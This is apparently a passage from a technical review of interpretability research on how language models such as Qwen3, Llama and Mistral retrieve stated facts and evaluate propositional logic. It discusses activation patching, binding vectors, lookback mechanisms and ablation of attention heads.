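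The same exchange is weak in Llama-3.1-8B and negligible in Mistral-7B. The revised study's discussion calls the mechanism universal, but its measurements do not support this. Llama and Mistral must still obtain the truth values, but they may do so at a different token. In Llama, the query token has a larger effect than the truth values in both prompt orders, so heads at that token may read the facts directly rather than through the variables.

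The Qwen3 result also needs to be reconciled with the causal mask, which means that patching tokens before the facts has no effect. A variable reference with an effect of 0.41 must therefore come after at least one changed fact, but the study does not specify where this token appears in expression-first prompts.

One possible layout is "R = (P and Q), P is True, Q is False, S is False. R or S is". The final question comes after the facts, so the model could look up the stated value of S at the last S. This would also help explain why the exchange is clearest in two-hop problems, since a one-hop prompt that ends "C is" doesn't mention any variable with a stated value after the facts. But if this is the layout, the peak is evidence for a lookup in the question, not in the expression at the start.

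### From constant re-access to hard problems

The first version of the study proposed that Qwen3 revisits the facts throughout its layers, because patching truth values had a comparatively large effect in the early, middle and late groups of layers. This evidence is weak because the effect was averaged over layers and measured as the absolute shift in the logit difference, so small random shifts in opposite directions could not cancel out.

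Chen and colleagues suggested that returning to the facts might let the model correct earlier misreadings, help it integrate the facts in later steps, or protect it if an intermediate representation degrades. They tested none of these functions. To test error correction, an experimenter could corrupt the copy of a fact at the closing bracket, check whether the model recovers, and then check whether blocking late attention to the original fact prevents the recovery. If blocking harmed performance only when the copy was corrupted, that would support a corrective or protective function. If it also harmed performance in uncorrupted runs, late reading would be part of the normal computation.

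The revision narrows the claim to say that re-access occurs mainly on hard problems. It introduces a measure called late fact restoration, which is how far the answer moves when the clean truth values are restored in late layers, and compares it with how difficult each rule is for the model. The mean correlation over eight experimental conditions is 0.449. The p-value is 0.0004 in a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the data to see how often chance would produce a correlation this strong.

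A correlation of 0.449 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in late restoration. If each condition contributes eleven points, one for each rule category, a correlation of this size in a single condition would have a p-value of about 0.17. The statistical support therefore comes from combining conditions, which are not independent because they share the same rules. The combined p-value reflects this only if each shuffle reassigns the rules in the same way across every condition.

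The correlation could also arise without any extra reading. A model is likely to be less certain on harder rules, and a given change in the logit difference changes the probability difference most when the model is uncertain. A late reading that adds one unit to the logit difference could therefore have more than fifty times as large an effect on the probability difference in a hard problem (a move from −1 to 0) as in an easy one (a move from −6 to −5). Repeating the analysis with logit differences would show how much of the correlation depends on the measure.

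Another possible explanation is that hard expressions take more layers to process, so the model reads the facts only once, but later than usual. Hard rules may also contain more variables, which would give the model more truth values to fetch. However, adding facts lowers the measured restoration, because the average then includes more unchanged facts. Comparing hard and easy expressions with the same number of facts would separate these possibilities.

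### When a fact token holds more than a fact

Chen and colleagues' patches also do not rule out a problem created by prompt order. In "C = (¬A or ¬B), A is True, B is False. C is", the value of B comes after both the expression and the fact about A, so the causal mask allows the vector at "False" to draw on both. By a late layer, that vector could hold the truth value of the whole expression. Restoring it would change the answer, but later heads might be reading a computed result rather than returning to the fact.

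Fact-first prompts avoid this in one-hop problems because the truth values come before the expression. In two-hop problems, a truth value can still come after a definition. In "A is True, B is False, C is ¬(A and B), D is True, C or D is", the value of D follows the definition of C, so its position can hold the values of both C and D. One-hop, fact-first prompts are therefore the cleanest test of whether late layers still read the facts, though even there the value of B may be stored with information about A.

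Changing only the operator would help identify what the fact positions hold. With A True and B False, "(¬A or ¬B)" is True and "(¬A and ¬B)" is False. An experimenter could write two prompts, each with one of these expressions followed by the same facts, and copy the late-layer vector at the value of B from one prompt to the other. The answer should not change if the vector contains only the fact, so a reversed answer would mean that the position holds information about the expression or its result.

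### Binding vectors

Before a model can look up the value of A, it must represent which truth value belongs to A. Researchers call this the binding problem. If A is True and B is False in the prompt, the model must store these pairings as well as the letters and values.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied it with prompts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then ask which city one of them lives in. They proposed that a model gives each pair an abstract label, or binding ID. It adds one vector for this label to the representation of the person and a matching vector to the representation of the country:

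person vector = content of the name + binding vector for pair k

country vector = content of the country + matching binding vector for pair k

When the question mentions Bob, the model finds the country whose label matches Bob's. The label does not depend on the particular name or country, so the model can use the same scheme for new pairs.

They first tested whether the content and the label can vary independently. At every layer, they replaced the activations at one country with those from the corresponding country in another prompt, and held the activations at the other names and countries fixed. LLaMA-30B then treated the new country as belonging to the original person. They also altered the model's positional information so that the two people or the two countries swapped places. This barely changed the answers, which suggests that the model did not match people to countries by their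 distance in the text.

To isolate the labels, Feng and Steinhardt averaged over 500 samples to estimate the difference between the vectors for the first and second pairs. They then used this difference to swap the labels but not the names or countries. The table gives accuracy relative to the original prompt.

| Labels exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
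|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping the labels on one side made the model give the other person's city almost every time. Swapping both sets restored the original matches. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect, so disturbing the activations does not alone explain the result.

The labels also worked across tasks. In prompts with three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the original binding vectors with vectors from other tasks. Accuracy was 88% with the task's own vectors, 80% with vectors from a task about fruits, 71% with vectors from one about coloured shapes and 47% with vectors from one with longer biographical descriptions. Guessing gives 33%. The interventions worked better in larger models of the LLaMA and Pythia families. But one question-answering task involved what Feng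 and Steinhardt call direct binding instead.

A similar experiment on logic prompts could swap the labels on the truth values in "A is True, B is False, (A and ¬B) is". If the model uses binding vectors, it should then answer as though A were False and B True, so its answer should change from True to False. The De Morgan example would not work because "¬A or ¬B" has the same value after the swap.

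Binding vectors explain how a model could look up a variable's truth value, but not when it does so. Feng and Steinhardt replaced activations at every layer, so their experiments cannot distinguish an early lookup from a late one.

### Three ways to retrieve a bound item

Later work finds that models use several kinds of information to select the right pair. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In one of its prompts, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves.

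They copied the vector at the last token from a second prompt, in which Ann is the second person listed and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. Three possible mechanisms predict different answers to the original prompt:

- A positional mechanism holds the instruction "second pair" and retrieves jam.
- A lexical mechanism holds the name Ann and retrieves ale, which Ann loves in the original prompt.
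- A reflexive mechanism holds a pointer to the item pie and retrieves pie.

The positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms all contributed. Near the beginning and end of lists of twenty groups, Gemma-2-2B relied mainly on position. In the middle, the positional mechanism accounted for only about 20% of its answers. Many of the other answers came from nearby groups, as if the positional information were only approximate. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms supplied more precise information in the middle of the list.

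The causal mask affects which of these mechanisms is available. In "Tim loves tea", the token "tea" can gather information about Tim, so when a later question names Tim, the model can use the name to find "tea". The token "Tim" cannot gather information about tea, because "tea" comes after it. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore has to obtain a pointer to Tim first and then use it to retrieve the name.

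Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the reflexive mechanism uses a pointer by copying a vector into the model's run on the original prompt from a second prompt, whose answer did not appear in the original. When they copied the vector at the layer just before retrieval, the model did not produce the absent answer, but when they copied it one layer later, the model did. The earlier vector apparently held a pointer to something missing from the original prompt, whereas the later one already held the answer.

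They then combined the mechanisms in a simple model of the answer probabilities, with a broad peak around the positional choice and narrow peaks at the lexical and reflexive choices. Its similarity to the language model's distribution averaged 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that used only an exact position scored 0.44, slightly below the 0.50 from giving every item equal probability.

In a logic prompt, "A is True" puts the value after the letter, so the lexical mechanism can work. PropLogic-MI problems contain only a few facts, so a positional mechanism may also be reliable. A pointer to the word "True" would be less useful if several facts had that value, unless it also specified which occurrence to use. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used distinct items within each prompt, so their results do not show how models handle repeated values.

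### Lookbacks in belief tracking

The closest evidence for a return to the same source token comes from tests using stories about what characters believe. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct stories in which Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model had to state what one character believes a container holds.

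They found that the model uses a process they call a lookback. The model copies a piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token beside the payload, which is the information the model may need. The other copy, the pointer, is placed at a later token. An attention head matches the pointer with the address and brings the payload forward.

The model uses two lookbacks to answer a question about Carla's cup. The first uses the order of the characters and objects to find that the answer is the second drink. The second uses "second drink" as a pointer to fetch the word "coffee". Both read from the token that names the drink but retrieve different information from it.

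| Layers, out of 80 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20–34 | The character and object tokens hold their order in the story |
| 33–38 | The drink tokens hold the order of the character, object and drink |
| 34–52 | The final token holds a pointer to the correct drink |
| 52–56 | The final token retrieves the word for that drink |

Prakash and colleagues used a second story to distinguish a pointer to the answer from the answer word. In this story, Carla appears first and fills the cup with tea. They copied its final-token vector into the original run, where the first drink was beer and the correct answer was coffee. Copying it in layers 34 to 52 made the model answer "beer", which was correct for neither story, so the vector must have carried the instruction to retrieve the first drink. After layer 56, the same intervention produced "tea", so by then the vector contained the word itself.

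They also tested what the drink tokens hold by reversing the order of the two story sentences. They replaced the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" in the original story with the vectors at the same words in the reordered one. This kept each word the same but changed its reference information. In layers 33 to 38, the replacement made the model answer with the other drink. The vector at a source token in a late layer can therefore affect the answer through the information it carries about order.

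This complication should not explain most of Chen and colleagues' late effect. Their clean and corrupted prompts usually have the same letters in the same order and differ only in truth values. Restoring a fact position then changes the truth value or something the model has computed from it, but not the variable's identity or place in the text.

Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories. Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, and in Qwen2.5-14B it also handled stories with three characters. Tests on an existing benchmark gave preliminary evidence of similar steps, although the model stored the information in different directions of its activation space.

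A third type of lookback shows how patching a single position can miss a connection. When the prompt included a sentence saying that one character could observe the other, patching that sentence in layers 10 to 23 changed the answer, as did patching the later question and answer tokens after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, the answer changed only when both were patched together. Prakash and colleagues attribute this gap to a mismatch between the address and the pointer, since each patch alone changed one and left the other at its original value.

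The lookback suggests a simpler reason than error correction for returning to a fact. A model can first work out which fact it needs and fetch the content later. The circuit that Hong and colleagues found in Gemma-2-9B similarly locates the relevant rule before it reads the relevant fact. But in the belief stories the model only has to copy a word, whereas in a logic problem it usually has to combine truth values after retrieving them.

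The timing also makes a lookback a plausible source of Qwen3's late effect. Layers 52 to 56 of an 80-layer model correspond to roughly layers 23 to 25 of a 36-layer model, close to where Chen and colleagues' late group begins in Qwen3-8B. Depths do not translate exactly between models, but a single retrieval at this point would produce some effect in the late group even if the model did not read the facts in the final layers.

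A simpler prompt could test whether Qwen3 uses such a pointer for truth values. "A is True, B is False, the value of B is" and "B is False, A is True, the value of B is" both have the answer False. An experimenter could copy the final-token vector from the second prompt into the first, one layer at a time. If that vector points to the first fact, the model should answer True. If it identifies the fact by the letter B, or already contains the retrieved value, the answer should stay False.

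## Specialised attention heads: classification and ablation

If late layers read the stated facts, they must do so through some of their attention heads. Chen and colleagues therefore look for heads whose attention patterns match the mechanisms they report elsewhere in the network. They sort the important heads into three roles (splitting, transmission and fact-retrieval), then ablate the heads in each role to see how much the answers depend on them.

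### The three attention patterns

| Role | What the head attends to | Where these heads concentrate | Proposed function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Commas | Early layers | Separates the facts from the expression |
| Transmission | Earlier tokens in the same segment | Middle layers | Gathers a segment's information at its last token |
| Fact-retrieval | Truth values, from the expression or the query | Middle to late layers | Brings the stated values forward |

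In "A is True, B is False, (¬A or ¬B) is", a splitting head would attend to the commas at positions 3 and 7. A transmission head would attend from the closing bracket to the letters and operators before it. A fact-retrieval head would attend from the closing bracket or the final "is" to the truth values at positions 2 and 6.

The depth ranges overlap considerably, so one layer can contain more than one type of head. In the first version of the study, the splitting heads of Qwen3-14B lie mainly in layers 0 to 15, the transmission heads in layers 10 to 30, and the fact-retrieval heads from layer 15 onward.

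Attention to a comma is hard to interpret. A head's attention has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant, and it often goes to punctuation. A head that attends to commas may therefore be marking boundaries or contributing very little. Patching cannot distinguish these cases, because a comma marks the same boundary in the clean and corrupted prompts, but ablation can at least show whether the head matters.

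The transmission pattern appears in attention maps as triangles within the facts and within the expression. Only the triangle in the expression is informative, because the causal mask produces the one in the facts. When the facts open the prompt, their tokens have nothing earlier to attend to, so every head keeps all of its fact-token attention within the facts. Even in the expression, some of the pattern is expected by default. If a head spread its attention evenly over all available tokens, expression tokens would place about 31% of their attention within the expression on average, and the closing bracket would place 47% there.

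Fact-retrieval is the most distinctive of the three patterns. Only two of the sixteen tokens in the example are truth values, so uniform attention from the final "is" would give them a combined 12.5%. A much larger share requires some form of selection. That selection might still be crude, since a head that attends equally to every "True" and "False" fits the description without picking out any particular variable's value.

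### How a head gets its label

Chen and colleagues first rank the attention heads by how much harm ablating each one does, and keep those whose removal does the most. They describe each retained head with six statistics about its attention, then use three weighted formulas to convert these into a score for each role. Each head gets the label of its highest-scoring role.

Three invented heads show what this rule preserves and what it discards.

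| Head | Splitting score | Transmission score | Fact-retrieval score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Splitting |
| Y | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.12 | Splitting |
| Z | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 | Splitting |

X fits its role well. Y fits two roles almost equally, and a small change to the weights would relabel it. Z doesn't fit any role. All three count as splitting heads in the totals.

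Every retained head must receive one of the three labels, so finding all three roles in every model is weak evidence that models divide the work this way. The depth at which each label appears is better evidence, because labelling heads by their highest attention score doesn't force the splitting heads to come early or the fact-retrieval heads to come late.

Two controls would show how much of this arrangement comes from training on text in general. One is to apply the same formulas to a randomly initialised copy of Qwen3. The other is to apply them to sentences with similar punctuation but no logic, such as "Anna is tall, Ben is short, the taller one is". If the trained model showed the same layers of splitting, transmission and retrieval on those sentences, the roles would describe how it reads any list of facts followed by a question.

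The first version of the study gives more detail on heads that do not fit a single category. It describes head 19 in layer 0 as both splitting the prompt and binding letters to truth values. Head 31 in the same layer combines binding with a strong tendency for each token to attend to itself, and head 22 in layer 1 combines self-attention with some retrieval of facts. Chen and colleagues take these examples as evidence that a single head can take part in several overlapping computations.

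That version also reports four further types in Qwen3-8B:

- Idle heads attend almost entirely to the first token. Head 4 in layer 7 did so even when Chen and colleagues put a full stop at the start of the prompt, and also on an unrelated sentence about the weather.
- Binding heads, in layers 0 to 10, link each letter to its truth value and each "¬" to the letter it negates.
- Self-processing heads, such as head 20 in layer 12, attend from each token mostly to that token itself.
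- Expression-processing heads, in layers 18 to 22, concentrate their attention within the expression.

Chen and colleagues did not test these types by intervention, so the types only describe attention maps. They do suggest that the three labels may group together heads with different functions. An expression-processing head attends within one segment, so it would probably score as a transmission head in the revised scheme. But it might evaluate the "or" or only carry information to the bracket, and both functions could produce the same attention pattern.

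In the first version, Chen and colleagues also find that the three attention patterns persist when the model gives a wrong answer because a problem is too deep or has too many elements. Splitting heads still attend to the delimiters, and fact-retrieval heads still attend to the truth values. They suggest that the model fails because of how it combines the heads' outputs. The attention patterns are therefore not enough for correct reasoning, and a head's label does not show whether the head does anything specific to the logic.

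### Removing heads by role

For each role, Chen and colleagues ablate the top 8, 16, 32 or 64 heads and test the model on held-out clean prompts. They also ablate a mixed set drawn from the top heads of all three roles, and random heads with no role. The table gives the average dPD for Qwen3-14B on fact-first prompts, where more negative values mean more harm.

| Heads ablated | Fact-retrieval | Transmission | Splitting | Mixed | Random |
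|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.09 | −0.39 | +0.02 |
| 16 | −0.37 | −0.43 | −0.14 | −0.53 | +0.03 |
| 32 | −0.58 | −0.51 | −0.21 | −0.62 | +0.05 |
| 64 | −0.74 | −0.72 | −0.39 | −0.81 | +0.04 |

The intact model answers 94.8% of these prompts correctly. Removing 64 splitting heads lowers this to 75.2%, and removing the largest mixed set lowers it to 53.0%, about as good as guessing. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy falls similarly, from 96.6% to 70.4% when 64 splitting heads are removed and to 52.2% when the mixed set is removed.

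Chen and colleagues report that in Qwen3, removing fact-retrieval heads does at least as much harm as removing transmission heads, and removing splitting heads does the least. They say this order holds regardless of the number of heads removed and the order of the prompt, but their figures are less consistent. In the table above, removing 8 or 16 transmission heads does more harm than removing the same number of fact-retrieval heads, and the order reverses only at 32. When the expression comes first in the prompt, removing 64 splitting heads from Qwen3-14B is no longer the least harmful.

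How the harm grows as more heads are removed may be more informative. Removing the top eight transmission heads does almost half as much harm as removing 64, compared with about a third for the fact-retrieval heads and a quarter for the splitting heads. Transmission therefore seems to depend on fewer heads than fact retrieval does. But the harm must level off partly because of how it is measured, since a model that is already close to guessing can't do much worse.

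The small effect of ablating the splitting heads is evidence that the ranking reflects something about the heads themselves, not just their layer. Lad and colleagues found that models tolerate damage to middle layers better than damage to early ones. If the layer alone determined the harm, ablating the early splitting heads should have done the most, but ablating heads in the middle layers did more.

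The roles can't be ranked in a comparable way for Llama-3.1-8B. Its accuracy on fact-first prompts is 60.2% before any ablation. Removing eight splitting heads or the smallest mixed set lowers it to 55.2%, and it is still 55.2% after removing 64. On expression-first prompts, accuracy falls from 69.2% to 58.4% and stays there. These constant accuracies suggest that the ablated model gives the same answer to every prompt, and that this answer is right for 55.2% or 58.4% of them, depending on the prompt order. If so, removing more heads can't distinguish one role from another.

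Mistral-7B's accuracy falls much further, from 99.4% to 47.0% on fact-first prompts without eight splitting heads, and to 41.2% without 64. Guessing on several hundred balanced prompts would rarely score as low as 41%, so Mistral too probably defaults to one answer. Chen and colleagues report that random ablation also damages Mistral badly, and they describe the model as "globally sensitive". Its results therefore provide no evidence that the labelled heads are special.

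The starting accuracies also complicate the comparison between the two models. Mistral answers 66.7% of all clean expression-first prompts correctly, but 99.8% of those in the ablation test, so the test must consist almost entirely of prompts that it can solve. Llama answers only 69.2% of the test prompts correctly before ablation, so its small drop may mean only that it had little accuracy to lose.

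### Importance and role

The random control in Qwen3 confirms that the selected heads matter, but it would give the same result if their role labels were meaningless. Removing 64 random heads from the 14B model has no harmful effect. Unlike the labelled heads, these have no role, and they also come from outside the pool that Chen and colleagues selected for the harm caused by removing each member. Heads that do little damage when removed one at a time will usually do little damage when removed together, so this selection could explain the result without any difference in role.

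Removing the random heads even improves the answers slightly. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) offers a possible explanation. It learns an adjustable gate for every head and uses the gates to classify heads as facilitating a task, interfering with it or irrelevant to it. A pool of the heads whose removal does the most harm leaves out the interfering heads, whose removal helps. Random heads drawn from outside the pool would then include a larger share of interfering heads than a random sample of the whole model, which would make the control look more harmless than ordinary random ablation.

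A fairer control would shuffle the labels within the pool, or compare each labelled set with other heads that do equal harm when removed individually. *Thought Anchors* (2025) studies a model that writes out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and finds a modest gap between removing random heads and removing "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on particular earlier sentences. Removing 512 receiver heads, of the model's 1,920 heads, reduced accuracy from 64.1% to 28%. Removing 512 other heads reduced it to 37%, a drop three-quarters as large. Removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference.

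Models also vary in how well they tolerate random ablation. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) measured accuracy on tasks that models learn from examples in the prompt. Ablating random heads reduced average accuracy from 75.1% to 48.2% in Llama2-7B and from 66.2% to 36.5% in Gemma-2B, but only from 74.8% to 73.5% in Llama2-13B. Mistral's sensitivity is therefore not unusual for its size. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it, and removing them from Llama2-7B reduced accuracy to 0.7%. Ablation can therefore still distinguish important heads from random ones in a sensitive model if accuracy can fall well below its level after random ablation, which is hardly possible when a task has only two possible answers.

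Chen and colleagues' ablation method could contribute to Mistral's collapse. They replace a head's output with its average at every position, including the first token, which many heads attend to heavily. Changing that token might disturb heads throughout the network. Repeating the ablation without changing the first token would test this.

Testing whether ablating each type of head has the specific effect its role predicts would test the taxonomy more directly than measuring total harm. If transmission heads carry information to the closing bracket, ablating them should weaken the effect of patching the bracket in middle layers. If fact-retrieval heads read the stated values, ablating them should weaken the effect of patching the truth values in late layers. Each ablation should leave the other effect largely intact. Ablating splitting heads should make the model more often attach a truth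 value to the wrong variable, or treat part of the expression as a fact. If all three ablations instead produced the same general drift towards a single answer, as in Llama, the labels would have little causal support.

### Heads that matter only for one task

A head that a logic problem depends on may be equally important for ordinary reading, so testing whether it is specific to logic requires a second task. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing a single selected head reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, from 78.5% to 50.4%, with no change in general performance. Removing five reduced it to 30.1%, while general performance fell by only 1.1 points. Chen and colleagues do not report such a comparison, so the heads they studied could be specific to logic or support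 any question about a list of facts.

Work on retrieval makes the second possibility plausible. *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks* examined eight tasks of extracting facts from company filings, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It identified the heads that retrieve the relevant text for each task and measured how removing them affected all eight tasks. Within each model, performance fell broadly across the tasks. The fact-retrieval heads in Qwen3 may belong to a similar general pool, which the model uses on logic prompts simply because they contain facts.

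Even a selective effect does not identify what a head contributes. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four tests of a head's role. The first three are whether removing the head harms task performance, whether a simple classifier can read task information from its output, and whether restoring that output repairs the damage in the same prompt. The fourth, and hardest, is whether the output carries the computation into a different prompt.

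Quirke applied these tests to versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. One set of five heads in Qwen passed the first test on clock times. Removing these heads reduced the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 on any other type of problem. Restoring the leading head's output at the prompt tokens reversed 82% of the damage caused by removing that head.

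The head then failed the fourth test, in which Quirke copied its output from a prompt that adds two times into one that subtracts them. This raised the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.209 nats, as expected if the head carried the instruction to add. But copying from a prompt with the same computation as the target raised it by 1.338 nats, so the head was carrying something broader about the source prompt than the operation.

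No head in the study transferred a computation cleanly. However, the full test covered only about eight of the fifteen combinations of model and problem type, and its sensitivity is uncertain. The same method detected known transferable signals when the receiving prompt left the task unspecified, but when the prompt specified a conflicting task, it detected a signal in only one of three small models that Quirke trained as a check. The negative results are therefore a reason for caution when inferring a head's role from ablation, but they do not prove that heads never carry operations.

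A corresponding experiment in propositional logic could test whether a head carries the operator. With A True and B False, "A and B" is False and "A or B" is True. If copying a head's output from the first prompt into the second changes the answer to False, the head might have carried either the operator "and" or the answer "False". Copying from a third prompt, "A or B" with both facts False, separates these explanations because its answer is also "False" but its operator is "or". A head is a good candidate for carrying the operator only if copying from the "and" prompt changes the answer and copying from the third prompt does not.

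### Reading a head by its output

Chen and colleagues label heads by where they attend, but two heads that both attend to "False" can write very different vectors to the residual stream.

Scoring a head by its output takes this into account. Let a(s) be the attention that a head at the final token gives to position s, and w(s) the amount by which the content it copies from s would raise the logit of the correct answer over that of the wrong one. Leaving aside the rescaling before the output, the head's direct contribution is

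contribution = a(1)w(1) + a(2)w(2) + … + a(T)w(T)

Suppose one head gives 0.80 of its attention to the value of B and has w = 0.1 there, while another gives it only 0.30 but has w = 1.5. From that position, the first contributes 0.08 and the second 0.45. Ranking by attention would put the first head above the second, although the second contributes more than five times as much. Comparing a head's contribution from the relevant fact with its contribution from the rest of the prompt shows whether it is retrieving that fact or favours one answer everywhere. In long documents where the answer paraphrases the source text, the performance of Qwen3 models collapses after fewer heads are removed when the heads are chosen by this kind of score than when they are chosen by attention.

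This distinction is especially important for negation. In the De Morgan example, B is False and the correct answer is True. A head that copied "False" from the fact to the final position would push the model towards the wrong answer, but it might still be essential if a later MLP layer reverses the copied value. The head's direct contribution would then be negative, even though removing the head would hurt performance. Output scores therefore complement ablation, but they can't replace it for heads that act through later components.

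A head's output can also represent the result of a computation instead of one of its inputs. Vicuna-33B, a chat model based on Llama, has two classes of heads whose activations represent true and false in tasks that combine several relations between entities. A search for such heads in Qwen3 could use all four assignments of A and B in "(¬A or ¬B)", which is False when both are True and True otherwise. A head that carries the value of B should produce different outputs for "A True, B False" and "A False, B True". A head that carries the result should produce similar outputs for those two assignments and when both are False, but a different output when both are True.

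Probing classifiers could run this search across all the heads at once, and researchers also use them to assign broader functions such as recalling knowledge or drawing inferences. Quirke's results show the limits of this approach. A simple classifier identified the type of problem from the combined output of five heads with 76% to 93% accuracy, depending on the model and problem, but the same sets of heads failed to transfer a computation. Information can be easy to read from a head because the head attends to a distinctive word, even if nothing later in the model uses that information.

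None of these methods explains why a head attends to one fact and not another. Finding out requires changing the query and key vectors separately, as Hong and colleagues did in the implication circuit. In Qwen3, copying only the keys from a prompt with the truth values of A and B swapped would show whether a fact-retrieval head selects a position by the value stored there. Copying only the query from a prompt that asks about a different variable would show whether the head selects by variable. Chen and colleagues' label doesn't distinguish between selecting by value and selecting by variable.

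### Backup heads

Ablation can also miss important heads, because other heads may compensate for their removal. When GPT-2 Small completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", several heads copy "Mary" to the output. If an experimenter removes them, other heads that had contributed little start copying the name, and the model still often gives the right answer. Interpretability researchers call the replacements backup heads and the effect self-repair.

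Suppose two heads in Qwen3 can both bring the value of B to the final token. Removing either one alone might lower the probability difference by 0.03, and removing both by 0.60. A ranking based on single removals would place both heads near the bottom and leave them out of the pool, so they would receive no role. They could even end up in the random control, but a random sample would seldom include both, so removing the control heads would still look harmless. The method may therefore label only the heads that lack a backup and miss others that contribute to the reasoning.

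In the first version of their paper, Chen and colleagues point out that removing one circuit may shift the computation to another, and they give this as a reason to study patterns across the network instead of minimal circuits. Their taxonomy still starts from the harm that removing heads does. Ablating sets of up to 64 heads reduces the problem of this shifting when a head and its backup have the same role, but only if both are in the pool.

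Experimenters can measure how much later heads compensate for a removed head by running the removal twice, first with all later heads held at their outputs from the intact run and then with those heads free to change. If the logit difference falls by 2 in the first run and by 0.5 in the second, the later heads have made up three-quarters of the loss.

The same procedure could clarify why late layers of Qwen3 still read the facts. Fact-retrieval heads occur in both middle and late layers, and the late ones might serve as backups for the earlier ones. If so, removing only the late heads should do little harm, while removing the middle-layer heads should make the late ones contribute more. If the late heads are instead part of the normal computation, removing them should do harm even with the earlier heads intact. Chen and colleagues ablate fact-retrieval heads from all depths together, so their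 results cannot distinguish these cases.

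## Evidence from reasoning that the model writes out

A model often does better on hard problems if it writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before its answer. In the two-hop problem "P is True, Q is False, R = (P and Q), S is False. R or S is", a model that answers at once has to derive R and use it within a single pass through its layers. If the value of R first appears after layer 20, only layers 21 and above can use it at later positions. If the model writes "R is False" first, that text becomes part of its input, and every layer can use it from then on. The number of layers still limits how much work the model can do in each step, but not how many steps it can take.

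Pan and colleagues describe heads that use the steps a model has written out. Cabannes and colleagues (2024) found "iteration heads", which attend to the previous written step to produce the next one. Written steps also make it harder to tell how the model organises its reasoning, because the text has its own order. Chen and colleagues therefore excluded written steps from their experiments, arguing that any organisation around them might belong to the text and not to the model.

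### Parallel routes in Llama-2

*How to think step-by-step* (Dutta, Singh and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of the heads behind written reasoning. It tested Llama-2-7B on problems from PrOntoQA, a dataset that uses invented words so that the model cannot rely on facts about the world learned in training. A typical prompt contains the facts that tumpuses are bright, every lempus is a tumpus and Max is a lempus, followed by the question of whether Max is bright. The model writes that Max is a lempus, that lempuses are tumpuses, that Max is therefore a tumpus, and so on.

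Dutta and colleagues divided this output into ten subtasks of three kinds: deciding what to write about next, copying a statement and inferring a new one. The heads used for the three kinds overlapped heavily, although the researchers had expected each kind to have its own. Using scores from the inference task alone, they could remove 475 to 663 of the model's 1,024 heads, depending on the subtask, and keep at least 88% of the answers that the full model got right.

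The model's behaviour changed about halfway through its 32 layers. A classifier could best tell whether a rule linked two words when it used their vectors from layers 10 to 15, while the heads that wrote the next word all appeared at or after layer 16. Information reached those heads by several routes at once, from the original question, the steps the model had already written and, wrongly, the solved examples in the prompt. Routes from the written steps were most common when the model had to infer something new. Writing a step therefore adds a source of information without replacing the original statements. However, Dutta and colleagues traced these routes from attention and from the word each head's output favoured, and did not block one route to test whether another would be enough alone.

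A model may still compute differently when it writes out its reasoning than when it answers directly. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites work by a different Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that written reasoning activates distinct sets of features.

### Three decisions in each step

*Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to a task closer to propositional logic. The prompts list numbered rules, such as "If O then U" and "If M then N", and facts, such as "O is true" and "M is true", and then ask about one letter. Following solved examples, the model writes a list of known facts, then a series of steps. Each step names one or more premises, gives the number of a rule and states the conclusion, which the model adds to its list.

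To answer a question about N here, the model first derives U from O, which the answer doesn't need, and then derives N from M. It writes the unneeded step because the examples use breadth-first search, which works through the known facts in order. The model therefore has to imitate a search procedure as well as reason correctly.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the difficult points by feeding correct solutions to four models and recording the probability each model gave to every token. They called a token uncertain if its probability was below 0.8. Most uncertain tokens came where the model had to choose a premise, decide whether to stop or add another premise, or choose a rule. The models were confident about most tokens outside these decisions, including punctuation and copies of known facts.

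The model's confidence can be low even when the logic is easy. When O and M both have a rule that applies, starting with either is valid, and only the search order makes O the expected token. Some of the uncertainty about premises is therefore about a convention in the examples.

### Changing one decision at a time

For each decision, Nguyen and colleagues built pairs of prompts with the same structure that call for different tokens at that point.

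| Decision | Change in the corrupted prompt | Effect on the expected token |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | The fact Q becomes K | The premise changes from Q to K |
| Premise | The solved examples follow a different search order | The model should pick another known fact |
| Stop or continue | "If B then E" no longer depends on B, and another rule now needs both B and R | After B, the model should add R instead of stopping |
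| Rule | "If L then N" moves from Rule 3 to Rule 2 | The rule number changes from 3 to 2 |
| Rule | The premise already written changes from I to V | The number changes to that of a rule about V |

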